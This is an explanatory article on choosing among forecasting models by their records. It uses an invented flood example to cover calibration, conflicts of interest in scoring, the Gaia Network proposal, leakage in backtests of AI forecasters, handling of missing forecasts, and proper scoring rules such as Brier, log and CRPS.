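# Choosing among competing forecasting models by their record of predictions

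## What it means to choose a forecaster by its record

Choosing a forecaster by its record is a way to decide whose predictions to rely on when several sources make different predictions about the same things. Someone compares each source's past predictions with what happened, scores each source, and from then on relies on the one with the best score. The forecaster may be a person, a team, a statistical model or an AI system, and the procedure does not require knowing how it made its predictions. Meteorologists have checked forecasts against outcomes since the nineteenth century, and economists, epidemiologists and election forecasters do so too.

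### Three flood models and the people who use them

Suppose a river floods its valley in about one week out of ten during the wet season. A farmer keeps cattle on a meadow beside the water and decides every week whether to move them uphill. An insurer sells yearly policies on the houses downstream. A river authority operates a relief gate and issues public warnings. All of them can get forecasts from three models, A, B and C, each of which gives a weekly probability that the river will rise above four metres at the town gauge.

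Such a number is a probability forecast, a figure between 0 and 100% for an event that will or will not have happened by a stated date. The outcome is then read from the gauge and written as 1 for a flood and 0 for none. A model's record is the dated list of its forecasts and their outcomes. The table below summarises three invented records over the same hundred weeks, with floods in ten of them. The last two columns show what those weeks cost a farmer who loses 5,000 whenever a flood catches the herd on the meadow, and who moves the herd whenever the expected loss exceeds the cost of moving it.

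| Model | Forecasts | Floods in those weeks | Total cost if a move costs 1,000 | Total cost if a move costs 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% every week | 10 of 100 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| B | 40% in 20 weeks, 2.5% in 80 weeks | 8 of 20, 2 of 80 | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| C | 90% in the same 20 weeks, 1% in the other 80 | 8 of 20, 2 of 80 | 30,000 | 70,000 |

These records differ in calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is calibrated, floods occur in about a fifth of the weeks to which it gives a 20% chance of flooding. Discrimination is how much higher a forecaster's probabilities are for events that happen than for those that do not.

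Model A is perfectly calibrated, because it gave a 10% chance of flooding a hundred times and ten floods came. But its forecast never changes, so it is useless to the farmer, who needs to know which weeks to move cattle. Anyone with the gauge's history could have worked out the same figure without a model. A constant forecast is less of a problem for the insurer, who sets one premium for the whole year. Model B is also calibrated, but it discriminates too, with an average forecast of 32.5% in the weeks that flooded and 7.5% in the weeks that stayed dry.

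Model C picks out the same twenty dangerous weeks as B, but its probabilities are badly exaggerated. Only 40% of the weeks it gave a 90% chance of flooding did flood. A farmer who can move the herd for 1,000 acts on any forecast above 20% and does as well with C as with B. A neighbour with a bigger herd that costs 3,000 to move should act only above 60%, and does worse with C than with the useless model A. Anyone who has C's record can correct the exaggeration by reading 90% as 40%, but this kind of correction can't turn A's forecasts into warnings, because they are 10% every week.

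### Forecaster, chooser and scorer

The arrangement involves three jobs, and problems arise when one party does two of them. The forecaster issues the probabilities. The chooser picks a forecaster and relies on its probabilities. The scorer sets the questions, keeps the dated forecasts, determines what the river did and computes the scores.

If the company that sells model C also scores it, the company may be able to improve C's record without publishing a false number. It can leave out the month when the gauge was under repair, or round a level of 3.98 metres up so that it counts as a flood in a week when C gave a 90% chance of one. It can also run five versions of the model and publish only the record of the luckiest.

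An insurer that scores the models it chooses among also has a reason to settle doubtful cases in favour of those that give low flood probabilities, because these let it sell cheaper policies. Modellers who want its business will soon learn that it prefers low probabilities. The river authority may build its own flood model and then have to decide whether to use it or an outside one. The staff who paid for the model, and who would have to explain dropping it, are poor judges of which is better.

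Small users often cannot afford a separate scorer. A farmer who records forecasts and floods in a diary both chooses the forecaster and scores it. This does little harm because there is nobody else to mislead, though a single meadow provides few outcomes to score. When more is at stake, the best protection is to let an outsider recompute the scores from forecasts that the scorer locked away in advance and readings from a gauge that none of the parties controls.

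### The Gaia Network proposal

*Gaia Network* (Leventov and Kaufmann, 2023) applies the idea to a whole network of models. The paper presents the network as a more practical route to the Open Agency Architecture, AI safety researcher David Dalrymple's plan to have advanced AI build a detailed simulation of the world and verify other AI systems inside it. The network would resemble the Web, with probabilistic models of particular parts of the world in place of pages. People, companies and AI systems would host models of whatever they know best, and others would query those models for predictions, including what would follow from a plan. Several models of one domain may coexist, and agents choose "which model makes the most accurate predictions for them", much as readers choose among competing websites.

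The farmer wants to know about one meadow next week, the insurer about thousands of houses over a year, and the authority about the levee over the next two days. A model can predict better than its rivals on one of these questions and worse on another, so the network doesn't need to choose one model for all of them.

To keep comparisons between models meaningful, the proposal attaches a "context" to every model, a machine-readable description of the system it models. The context specifies which sensors and data streams feed the model, which controls its outputs drive, and how both connect to the model's internal variables. It may cover a single plot of land or all farms. In the valley, a model of the town gauge and a model of all rivers in the region would have different contexts, so someone choosing between them would know not to compare their raw scores directly.

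The network would score models by free energy, which roughly measures how poorly a model's expectations fit the incoming data, with a penalty for needless complexity. Each agent computes it privately, for its own context. Leventov and Kaufmann hope to turn reductions in free energy into a shared currency for pricing knowledge, but they concede that it is still unsettled whether one agent's units can be exchanged for another's.

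Their design gives every agent on the network all three jobs. Each agent must contain a model, so it is a forecaster, and it also scores what it receives and chooses what to use. This is harmless for an agent that keeps its scores to itself, like the farmer with the diary, but it becomes a problem once agents pass their ratings on to others or earn money from them.

Leventov and Kaufmann describe several defences against bad models. Contributors can add to the network's history but cannot erase it, so a flood of false models adds noise without replacing existing knowledge. Agents can later revisit that history and change the weights, raising models that have proved good and lowering the rest. They can also run trust models, which estimate, for example, how likely a dataset is to be bogus given its supplier and that supplier's past behaviour. Leventov and Kaufmann argue that, over time, junk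 becomes harder to contribute and the network grows more robust with each bad model it has dealt with.

They call this argument heuristic and say that their evidence for it is so far indirect. They argue that the network converges on the truth to the extent that agents can filter out contamination, and that filtering takes little effort to the extent that the network already holds the truth. Each claim assumes the other's conclusion. The argument therefore gives a reason to think that a mostly sound network would stay sound, but much less reason to think that a new one, with few models and many interested contributors, would become sound.

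The separate defences differ in strength. A history that nobody can rewrite is clearly worth having because it stops a forecaster from deleting its failures. Re-weighting works only after outcomes have exposed the bad model, by which time the farmer may have lost the herd. Trust models are also forecasts (Leventov and Kaufmann treat them as further models on the network), so somebody has to score them too, and a supplier can behave well for years, then exploit that trust with one profitable lie. Leventov and Kaufmann also describe a case that re-weighting cannot fix. If a model gives an event a probability of exactly zero, Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, can never raise it. A flood model whose builders left out the possibility of a levee breach implicitly gives that event a probability of zero.

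### What exists of the network

Kaufmann's company, Digital Gaia, built a prototype called Fangorn in the first half of 2023, before the proposal appeared. Each node represents a piece of farmed land. The node selects a suitable local model and data, estimates the state of the land, predicts how it will develop and shares what it has learned with other nodes. The company worked with Savimbo, an organisation that manages community farming and conservation projects in Colombia, and used GPT-4 to help turn expert knowledge into a model. The assessments were meant for investors and donors, among others. Part of the data came from the projects' own reports, so this was another case of an interested party helping to keep the record, although public satellite data offered some check.

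A co-author reported in the discussion beneath the proposal that the pilot's users kept asking for a production version. He added that the team had not fully implemented or validated the free-energy economics or the trust models, which would put a price on a good record and keep out bad contributors. Fangorn provides some evidence that separate models can share what they learn, but it did not test whether choosing forecasters by their records leads to better forecasts.

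In February 2024 Walters joined Kaufmann and Leventov on a project to make AI systems safer with a shared causal model of the world. In *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested gatekeepers, programs that simulate what a system is about to do and override it when the risk looks too high. They simulated 24 cars on a motorway, studied twelve of them, and gave gatekeepers to either four or all of those twelve. Every five steps a gatekeeper ran 128 simulated futures, each ten steps long, and switched its car from aggressive to defensive driving if the expected loss passed a threshold. Over 1,200 runs, four gatekeepers reduced crashes only slightly. With twelve, crashes stayed close to the level of an all-defensive fleet for the first half of the run and then rose above it.

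The experiment is relevant to acting on forecasts but hardly to choosing among them. The gatekeepers could fully observe their environment and sampled possible futures from its actual probabilities, so they had no rival models to compare. Walters and colleagues also dropped the part of free energy that deals with uncertainty, leaving an ordinary expected utility calculation.

In *Gaia Lab*, an ErUM-Data-Hub directory entry last changed in July 2025, the research group says it "will establish" a protocol for communication between models in the network. Kaufmann's *Gaia*, the abstract of an undated seminar talk, lists credit assignment (working out which contributor deserves credit for a good result) among the key design challenges. So the proposal is best read as a careful description of what choosing by record would need at scale, with the hardest parts still to be tried.

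### Other ways to choose

Most people choose forecasters by reputation rather than by record. The farmer probably uses the model that the neighbours use, or the one from the university with the good name. Reputation is easy to check, and it is available on the first day, when a new model has no record. But the chooser doesn't see the evidence behind it. People may trust a team to forecast winter floods only because it earned a good name forecasting summer droughts, and a reputation can last for years after the staff who earned it have left.

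The river authority employs hydrologists, so it can inspect a model directly and find faults before they cause forecast errors. A model that treats the levee as unbreakable may have an excellent record for thirty years, until the levee fails, but a competent reader of the equations could find that assumption in an afternoon. The farmer has no such expert to consult. Even experts learn little from inspecting a large neural network, since most of its internal quantities have no agreed meaning. A formal proof about a model is only as good as the model, and Leventov and Kaufmann warn that guarantees based on oversimplification create false certainty.

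A third option is for everyone to agree on one model, as Wikipedia maintains one article per subject. This helps with public warnings, because the authority cannot tell one village to leave based on model B while the next stays put based on model A. But an error in the shared model affects everyone at once, and with no other model in use, nobody may notice it beforehand. To keep warnings consistent and still have a way to notice errors, the valley could issue warnings from one agreed model while continuing to score the others against it.

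### What the method takes for granted

A model's record is a good guide only under certain conditions, which the valley partly meets. The models' forecasts must cover comparable questions. If B issued forecasts only in the dry months and C only in the wet ones, B would look far more accurate because dry weeks are easier to forecast.

Outcomes also have to arrive soon enough to be useful. Leventov and Kaufmann count on every model being tested against reality with as little delay as possible, and the farmer does learn the outcome within a week. The insurer, worried about a once-in-a-century flood, may wait a lifetime for a single outcome. The authority can never observe how high the water would have risen if it had left the gate shut.

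The forecasts in the record must be what the forecasters believed. Forecasts in a modeller's private notebook usually meet this condition. Once a contract depends on the score, however, a modeller may gain by publishing a forecast that is bolder than the evidence supports, or one that is closer to a competitor's.

Finally, the river has to keep behaving much as it did during the record. If a town upstream paves over the fields that used to soak up the rain, model B's hundred-week record comes from a time when the river behaved differently, and the model that did worst over those weeks may now predict the river best.

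## Setting the questions and recording the forecasts

Before any model makes a forecast, the scorer has to write down what will count as a flood. For the week of 2 November 2026, the question might be whether the town gauge will read above 4.00 metres at any time from Monday to Sunday, according to the readings the river authority publishes the following Wednesday. The question also needs a resolution rule for foreseeable problems. The rule could forbid rounding, name an upstream gauge to use if the town gauge fails, and drop the week for every model if both fail.

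Naming a single source in advance prevents most later arguments. One question in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* was what a gallon of regular gasoline would cost on average in the United States in April 2026, and figures from the government's energy statistics site settled it at $4.103. (Metaculus is a forecasting platform, and FutureEval is its series of tests for AI forecasters.)

### Collecting the forecasts

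All the models should get the same questions at the same time, with the same deadline. Each forecast needs a time stamp from somebody other than the modeller, and it should stay sealed until the deadline so that nobody can copy it. A scorer without special software can ask each modeller to publish a hash of the forecast file before the deadline and release the file after it. The hash is a short code computed from the file, and it will no longer match if anyone changes even one digit.

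ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's public leaderboard for AI forecasters, runs a round every two weeks, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*. The organisers draw 500 questions ten days ahead, publish them at midnight UTC, close submissions just before the next midnight and release the forecasts a day later. The European COVID-19 Forecast Hub gave epidemic modellers a longer window. Under the rules in its *Preparing to submit*, teams filed forecasts once a week between Thursday and Monday on GitHub, a code-sharing site that dates every change. The dates make the record easy to audit, but a team that files on Monday can read what others filed on Thursday.

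The forecaster also has to stay the same. If the company behind model B replaces it in week 60, the record from the first 59 weeks belongs to the old version, and the new version should start its own. For an AI system, the version includes the prompt and the search tool, since changing either can change the forecasts. Metaculus runs its own test bots on a standard prompt and puts the model and the search provider in each bot's name. It ranks a model only on forecasts made within a year of its first, because accuracy tends to fall as the training data get older.

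After the deadline, the scorer waits for the outcome, reads it from the named source and saves a copy of what the source showed that day. Questions that can settle early need extra care, such as whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*. On the platform's ordinary questions, a forecast counts toward an average score for as long as it stands. The Moon question can resolve yes at any time but no only at the end, so if scoring stopped at the landing, a forecaster could gain by starting near 100% and coming down later. To prevent this, Metaculus includes the time between an early landing and the closing date in the average, with a score of zero. Scoring was simpler in the bot tournament that Metaculus (2024) described, because each question stayed open for 24 hours and only the last forecast counted.

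### Live tests and backtests

This procedure is a live test. Nobody knows the answers when the forecasts come in, so the answers can't leak into the forecasts, but the test is slow. The farmer's hundred questions, at one a week, take nearly two years. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that even with hundreds of questions a round, they need about 50 days of forecasts to estimate a model's performance reliably. They keep new models off the leaderboard until then.

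A backtest, which tests a model on past questions using only the information available at the time, can produce scores in an afternoon. This can work well for a flood model with few inputs, provided its builders did not tune it on the test years. An AI system trained on much of the web is harder to backtest, because information about the outcomes can reach it in several ways. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem, called leakage, in published tests.

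Sometimes a question's presence in the test reveals its answer. Suppose somebody asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A model given this question in a 2025 backtest can infer that the answer is no, because nobody could have confirmed a yes by then. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a set by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early and needed no forecasting. In a set by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% were trivial for a similar reason. Testers can prevent this by keeping only questions for which the scorer could have verified every possible answer by the date of the test.

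Questions written afterwards from news reports have a different fault. They tend to be about things that happened, because those are mostly what newspapers report. One question in a set by Dai and colleagues was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would have thought to ask that beforehand. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in the set are too specific in this way, though they call the judgement subjective.

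They also measured how much the wording of the questions reveals about the answers. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on earlier questions and tested it on later ones without giving it any news. It exceeded 80% accuracy on yes/no questions, where guessing would get 50%, and reached up to 80% on four-choice questions, where guessing would get 25%. It scored only 55% and 59% on questions from two forecasting platforms. Pairing each question with a slightly altered one that has the opposite answer partly fixes the problem. It is safer to write questions only from articles that appeared before the event, and then to test a weak classifier like DeBERTa on the finished set. If the classifier does well, the scorer should rewrite the questions.

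Many AI forecasters also search the web, and search engines enforce date limits poorly. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, among pages from January to September 2024. One result, dated January, mentioned the prize, which the committee announced in October. Even when pages are dated correctly, the order in which they are ranked can reveal later events. A search for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 returned results about US politics, although the date became associated with politics only in 2021.

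A filter can discard pages that mention later events, but this can make the forecaster look better than it is. An updated page may originally have pointed to the wrong outcome, and discarding it removes that misleading evidence too. It is sounder to search an archive of pages saved at the time, using a method that contains no later knowledge, such as plain word matching, though the search results will probably be worse.

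Stated training cutoffs are unreliable too. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 replied that it knew of no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They concede that it may have guessed, since in October the press was already discussing a visit. The strict remedy is to test a model only on events after its public release, and a weaker one is to leave a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff. Even the strict remedy fails if the developer later adds recent facts to the system's standing instructions. Developers are also releasing models sooner after their cutoffs, which leaves fewer past questions to test them on.

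Paleka and colleagues do not prove that leakage inflated any particular result. But any leakage would probably help some models more than others, because models differ in their cutoffs and search tools, and unequal help can change the ranking. Masking, which hides parts of a past event from the model, controls leakage only in part, so *From Forecast Scores to Auditable Benchmarks* treats its results on 24 masked past events as descriptive only. Backtests are good for finding bugs and discarding weak models, but the final choice should rest on live forecasts.

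### When models leave questions unanswered

Even a live test is misleading if modelers can choose which questions their models answer. Suppose a new model, D, forecasts only in the 80 weeks when B gave a low chance of flooding, and gives a 5% chance each time, while B forecasts in all 100 weeks, as before. The table gives their Brier scores, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a flood, 0 for no flood). Lower scores are better.

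| Model | 80 quiet weeks | 20 dangerous weeks | Average over weeks answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.0244 | 0.2400 | 0.0675 |
| D | 0.0250 | no forecast | 0.0250 |

D has a much better average than B, but B does better in the weeks when both make forecasts. D is also no help to the farmer in the weeks when most of the floods come.

A scorer can require an answer to every question. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) do this for AI systems in *ForecastBench*, and they fill in any missing forecasts. For questions built from datasets, they enter 50%. For questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, they enter the crowd's forecast, so that no one gains an edge just by collecting the crowd's numbers. These rules seem to have changed since. Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line*, an outside analysis of ForecastBench's data, that models now need 95% coverage to appear on the leaderboard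 and that missing forecasts are set to 50%.

D's average score depends on which forecast the scorer enters for the weeks D skipped. Entering 50% raises the average to only 0.070, just behind B's, because a flood was about as likely as not in those weeks and 50% was a decent forecast. Entering 10%, the long-run frequency of floods, raises it to 0.086.

The effect is larger when questions differ in scale. *Handling missing forecasts*, a guide to the forecast-scoring software scoringutils, works through an example with four COVID-19 models. One of them, UMass-MechBayes, forecast deaths but not cases. Case numbers are much larger than death numbers, and so are the errors in forecasting them. The table shows how that model fares when its missing forecasts are handled in different ways (lower scores are better).

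| Treatment of missing forecasts | Score | Rank among four |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 52.7 | 1 |
| Compare only on targets all four forecast | 49.6 | 2 |
| Enter the other models' average score | 11,236 | 3 |
| Enter a simple baseline model's score | 14,268 | 3 |
| Enter the worst score of any model | 15,390 | 4 |

The model's rank falls from first to last even though none of its forecasts change. The comparison on shared targets is the fairest measure of its skill, but it covers only deaths, so a hospital that needs to know about cases can't use it as a guide.

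Another approach is to score each forecast against other forecasts on the same question. Metaculus starts from the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Its peer score is the average difference between one forecaster's log score and everyone else's, times 100. The tournament ranks forecasters by the sum of their peer scores over all questions, counting skipped questions as zero and adjusting the weights of closely linked questions. Metaculus reports that in the spring 2026 tournament, two bots had average scores good enough for the top five but placed 21st and 41st because they answered only 137 and 51 of the 297 questions.

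The same idea works with squared errors in the valley. Suppose model A also competes, and each week every model that answers scores the average squared error of its rivals minus its own. Over the hundred weeks, B gains 2.05 points, D gains 0.18 and A loses 2.23. Skipping weeks no longer puts D ahead of B, but D still finishes ahead of A, which lost 1.8 points in the dangerous weeks that D skipped. So a model that is likely to do worse than its rivals on a question still gains by not answering it.

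Relative scores also depend on who else answered, which is awkward when models come and go over several years. Bastani and colleagues therefore adjust for the difficulty of each question:

adjusted score = (forecast − outcome)² − difficulty

For market questions, a question's difficulty is the squared error of the market's forecast. For dataset questions, a regression splits each score into a part due to the forecaster and a part due to the question. The regression allows comparison of two models that never answered the same question, as long as other models connect them by answering some of each one's questions. In *An IRT forecasting model*, Budescu, Lewis and colleagues also estimate how sharply each question separates good forecasters from poor ones.

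According to Dominus, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested its method in simulations, rankings from adjusted scores correlated 0.91 with the true rankings, compared with 0.81 for peer scores and 0.64 for plain Brier scores. But a comparison through intermediate models is still indirect. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, answered ForecastBench's questions only once, in July 2024. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, and Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that it and the superforecasters answered no questions in common. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, raises the same objection in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

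Dominus also found that the adjustment overcorrects. On questions where the market's squared error was higher, the average forecaster's was higher by only two-thirds as much, so a model that happens to face hard questions looks slightly too good. The distortion was negligible for the superforecasters.

The published figure, the Brier Index, runs from 0 to 100, with higher values better. Index values from different dates are not comparable, because the conversion from adjusted scores depends on the average difficulty of all the questions in the pool. According to Dominus, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although their forecasts were two years old and had not changed.

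Someone who can set the rules for the forecasts should require every model to answer every question and announce beforehand what forecast will be substituted for a missing answer. If they have to rely on someone else's record, they should compare the models on the questions they have in common, or adjust the scores for question difficulty if there are too few of those.

### Disputed and revised outcomes

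Some outcomes remain unclear however carefully the scorer words the question. In its competitions, Metaculus decides every resolution at its sole discretion and does not score questions that it annuls or finds ambiguous. If it later corrects a resolution, it normally does not change the announced prizes and rankings. This suits a contest, which has to pay its winners at some point, but someone choosing a model has no such deadline and should recompute the scores whenever they find an error.

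Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% in the recorded outcomes of automatically generated questions that an AI search tool resolved. Such errors do most damage under the log score, which heavily penalises very confident forecasts when the recorded outcome contradicts them. In a simplified model, true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the scorer records a share η of outcomes wrongly. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities then scores best by keeping all forecasts between 2η/(1 + 2η) and 1/(1 + 2η). If 2% of outcomes are wrong, these limits are 3.8% and 96.2%, so even a few errors give forecasters a reason to understate their confidence.

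Official figures can also change after publication. Karger and colleagues resolve dataset questions to the latest available figure, which makes the record more accurate but means that old scores can change. Using the first published figure keeps scores stable but preserves any errors in it. Either rule works if the question specifies it, and the scorer should save both figures. Revisions also cause leakage in backtests. Enron, the American energy company, drastically restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer hold the original numbers. A backtest on the year 2000 that uses the restated earnings gives the model information that no investor had at the time.

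### Matching the questions to the decision

A well-kept record may still cover the wrong questions. Paleka and colleagues found that about half of the 6,402 questions in ForecastBench's question bank came from one database of armed conflict and protest. The organisers draw equal numbers from each source, so the published rounds are less lopsided than the bank. But the dataset questions follow a few templates, such as whether a French weather station will be warmer on one date than on another. Dominus found that half of the market questions were priced within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so forecasters in the market were already nearly certain of the answers. Metaculus staff write and select FutureEval's questions, favouring events of global importance, and include numerical questions as well as yes/no ones.

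The time horizon can also mislead. ForecastBench's dataset questions cover horizons from a week to ten years, but a model's record in its first months can contain only the short ones. The insurer, which sells yearly policies, would learn little from them. It should write questions with the same horizon and damage threshold as its own decisions. If it has to use an existing record, it can recompute the scores using only the questions closest to its own.

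### Signs of a faulty record

The quickest check is to count the forecasts. If model C's record covers a hundred weeks but holds only 93 forecasts, the buyer should look up what the river did in the other seven. The buyer should do the same for weeks whose questions were annulled. A few annulments are normal, but they should not fall mostly in weeks when the vendor's model was badly wrong.

Suspiciously specific wording is another sign that a question was written after the event. Paleka and colleagues quote a question on whether a recall of apple juice would expand to "133,500 cases", a figure that nobody would have picked in advance. If nearly every question in a set resolves as yes, the author probably wrote the set after the events. A sharp drop in an AI system's accuracy on events after its release suggests that it learned some of the earlier answers in training, although the later questions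 may also have been harder.

The buyer should also check that every forecast has a date and a version number, and that an outsider who recomputes the scores gets the same results. If the vendor releases only an average and withholds the individual forecasts, the buyer cannot make any of these checks and should treat the model as having no record.

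## Scoring the forecasts

A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a number. Scorers have to choose the rule carefully, because forecasters who know it may adjust their forecasts to suit it. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that weather forecasters often found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to predict the weather. He proposed a score that gave them no reason to adjust their forecasts in this way. He added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are twice as large as today's Brier scores.

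### Rules under which honest forecasts score best

Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if no forecaster can raise its expected score by reporting something other than what it believes. Let x be the outcome (1 for a flood, 0 for none), y the reported probability and S(y, x) the score, with higher values better. A forecaster that believes the probability is p and reports y has an expected score of

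p × S(y, 1) + (1 − p) × S(y, 0)

A scoring rule is proper if, whatever the probability p of an event, reporting y = p gives the highest expected score. It is strictly proper if every other report gives a lower expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) trace the idea to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. Their paper, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, became the standard reference after a journal published it in 2007.

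The quadratic score, 1 − (y − x)², passes the test. Its expected value is

1 − p(1 − y)² − (1 − p)y² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (y − p)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when y = p. Reporting y therefore worsens the score by (y − p)² on average. A modeller who believes that a flood has a 40% chance but publishes 90% loses an average of 0.25 points per forecast. The algebra is the same if p stands for the true probability rather than a belief, so the score can measure accuracy as well as encourage honesty.

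The log score, which goes back to Good, is ln y if the flood comes and ln(1 − y) if it doesn't. The expected loss from reporting y instead of p is

p ln(p/y) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − y))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average amount by which the log probability of the outcome under p exceeds its log probability under y. It can't be negative because ln t is at most t − 1 for any positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Substituting t = y/p and then t = (1 − y)/(1 − p) shows that the negative of the loss is at most (y − p) + (p − y) = 0. The loss is zero only when y = p, so the log score is strictly proper too. The modeller who reports 40% as 90% loses 0.75 points per forecast. A model that gives a flood a probability of zero scores minus infinity if the flood comes, and its total stays there however well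 it forecasts afterward.

Absolute error, |y − x|, rewards forecasters for exaggerating their beliefs. Its expected value is p + (1 − 2p)y, a straight line in y, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 0% when p is below one half and 100% when p is above. The table applies the rules to the three flood models from the valley and a fourth that forecasts 0% every week. Lower is better in the first two columns and higher in the third.

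| Model | Mean absolute error | Brier score | Total log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (10% every week) | 0.180 | 0.0900 | −32.5 |
| B (40% or 2.5%) | 0.135 | 0.0675 | −22.8 |
| C (90% or 1%) | 0.144 | 0.1177 | −38.5 |
| 0% every week | 0.100 | 0.1000 | −∞ |

By absolute error, the best model is the one that never warns anybody. B wins under both proper rules.

### Why proper rules can rank models differently

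There are infinitely many strictly proper rules, and Gneiting and Raftery show how to build all the regular ones. For a yes/no event, each rule can be built from a curve that bends upwards over the probabilities from 0 to 1. If a forecaster reports y, its score is read from the tangent to the curve at y. The score is the tangent's height at 1 if the event happens and its height at 0 if it doesn't. If the event has probability p, the expected score is therefore the tangent's height at p. Each tangent lies below the curve except where it touches, so the forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting p. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy characterised proper rules for finite sets of outcomes in 1956, and Gneiting and Raftery completed the general result.

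At p, the gap between the curve and the tangent is the expected loss from a wrong report. Each rule has its own curve, so the gap differs from rule to rule. All strictly proper rules rank the true probability first, but two rules can rank the same pair of wrong reports in opposite orders.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) compares the quadratic and spherical scores using an example in which the true probability is 0.7 and two forecasters report 0.9 and 0.51. The spherical score divides the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome by √(y² + (1 − y)²), where y is the reported probability. The table adds the log score and an honest report of 0.7. All figures are expected scores, and higher is better.

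| Rule | Report 0.70 | Report 0.51 | Report 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.790 | 0.754 | 0.750 |
| Log | −0.611 | −0.685 | −0.765 |
| Spherical | 0.762 | 0.713 | 0.729 |

The quadratic score depends on distance, so 0.51 scores slightly better than 0.9 because it is closer to 0.7. Under the log score 0.9 does much worse, because it leaves only 10% for an outcome that happens 30% of the time. The spherical score depends on the angle between the forecast and the truth when each probability y is drawn as an arrow with coordinates y and 1 − y. The arrow for 0.9 is about 17 degrees from the truth and the arrow for 0.51 is about 21 degrees from it, so 0.9 scores better.

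When neither of two models is right, scoring rules can rank them differently because the rules weigh errors differently, and more data will not settle the disagreement. The scorer should announce one rule beforehand so that nobody can later pick a rule to favour a particular model. Scores under the other rules are still worth computing, because if the leader changes with the rule, the choice depends on which errors would harm the chooser most.

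### Splitting the Brier score

A single score doesn't show why a model did badly. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

To compute calibration error and discrimination, the scorer groups the weeks by forecast, for example all the weeks in which model C gave 90%. Calibration error is the squared gap between the forecast and the frequency of floods in its group, averaged over all weeks. Discrimination is the squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, averaged in the same way. Meteorologists call these two parts reliability and resolution. Uncertainty is the overall frequency multiplied by one minus that frequency. It depends only on the river, so it is the same for every model.

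| Model | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.0900 |
| B | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0900 | 0.0675 |
| C | 0.0502 | 0.0225 | 0.0900 | 0.1177 |

Nearly all of C's calibration error comes from the 20% of weeks in which it forecast 90%, which contribute 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.4)² = 0.05. Its discrimination equals B's, so correcting its exaggerated probabilities would lower its score to B's 0.0675. Someone who compared only total scores would have rejected C and kept A.

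Brier found a milder case in 85 forecasts of rain. Rain was more frequent when the forecaster gave it a higher probability, but Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust the probability scale. Anyone choosing between models should test such a correction on later weeks, because a correction fitted to a record will always look good on that record.

The split is exact only if all the forecasts in a group are the same. If scorers group different probabilities into ranges, such as 30% to 40%, the parts don't quite add up to the total. Small groups also tend to make both calibration error and discrimination look larger than they are, because chance affects their flood frequencies more.

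### Scoring forecasts of quantities

The river authority needs to know how high the water will rise as well as whether it will pass four metres. A full forecast of the peak gives, for every height z, the probability F(z) that the river will stay at or below z. To score it, the authority can treat each height as a separate yes/no question, take the squared error on each, and add them up over all heights:

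CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{x ≤ z})² dz

Here x is the observed peak, and the term 1{x ≤ z} equals 1 if the peak was at or below z and 0 otherwise. This is the continuous ranked probability score, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation* credits to Matheson and Winkler (1976). The score is in metres, and lower is better. The table shows how three forecasts would score for two peaks.

| Forecast of the peak | River peaks at 4.2 m | River peaks at 5.0 m |
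|---|---|---|
| Exactly 4.0 m | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Any height from 3.5 to 4.5 m, equally likely | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| Any height from 3.0 to 5.0 m, equally likely | 0.19 | 0.67 |

For a forecast of one exact height, the score is the absolute error. If the river peaks inside the narrower range, that range scores better than the wider one, but it scores worse if the river rises higher than expected.

Some forecasters publish only an interval, such as an 80% chance that the river will peak between 3.2 and 4.4 metres. Gneiting and Raftery's interval score is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. The penalty is the distance from the outcome to the nearer end of the interval, multiplied by 2/(1 − coverage), which is 10 for an 80% interval and 40 for a 95% interval. If the river peaks at 4.1 metres, the example interval scores 1.2, and if it peaks at 4.6 metres, the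 interval scores 1.2 + 10 × 0.2 = 3.2. The score needs both terms because width alone would favour an interval of zero width, and the penalty alone would favour one that covers every possible height.

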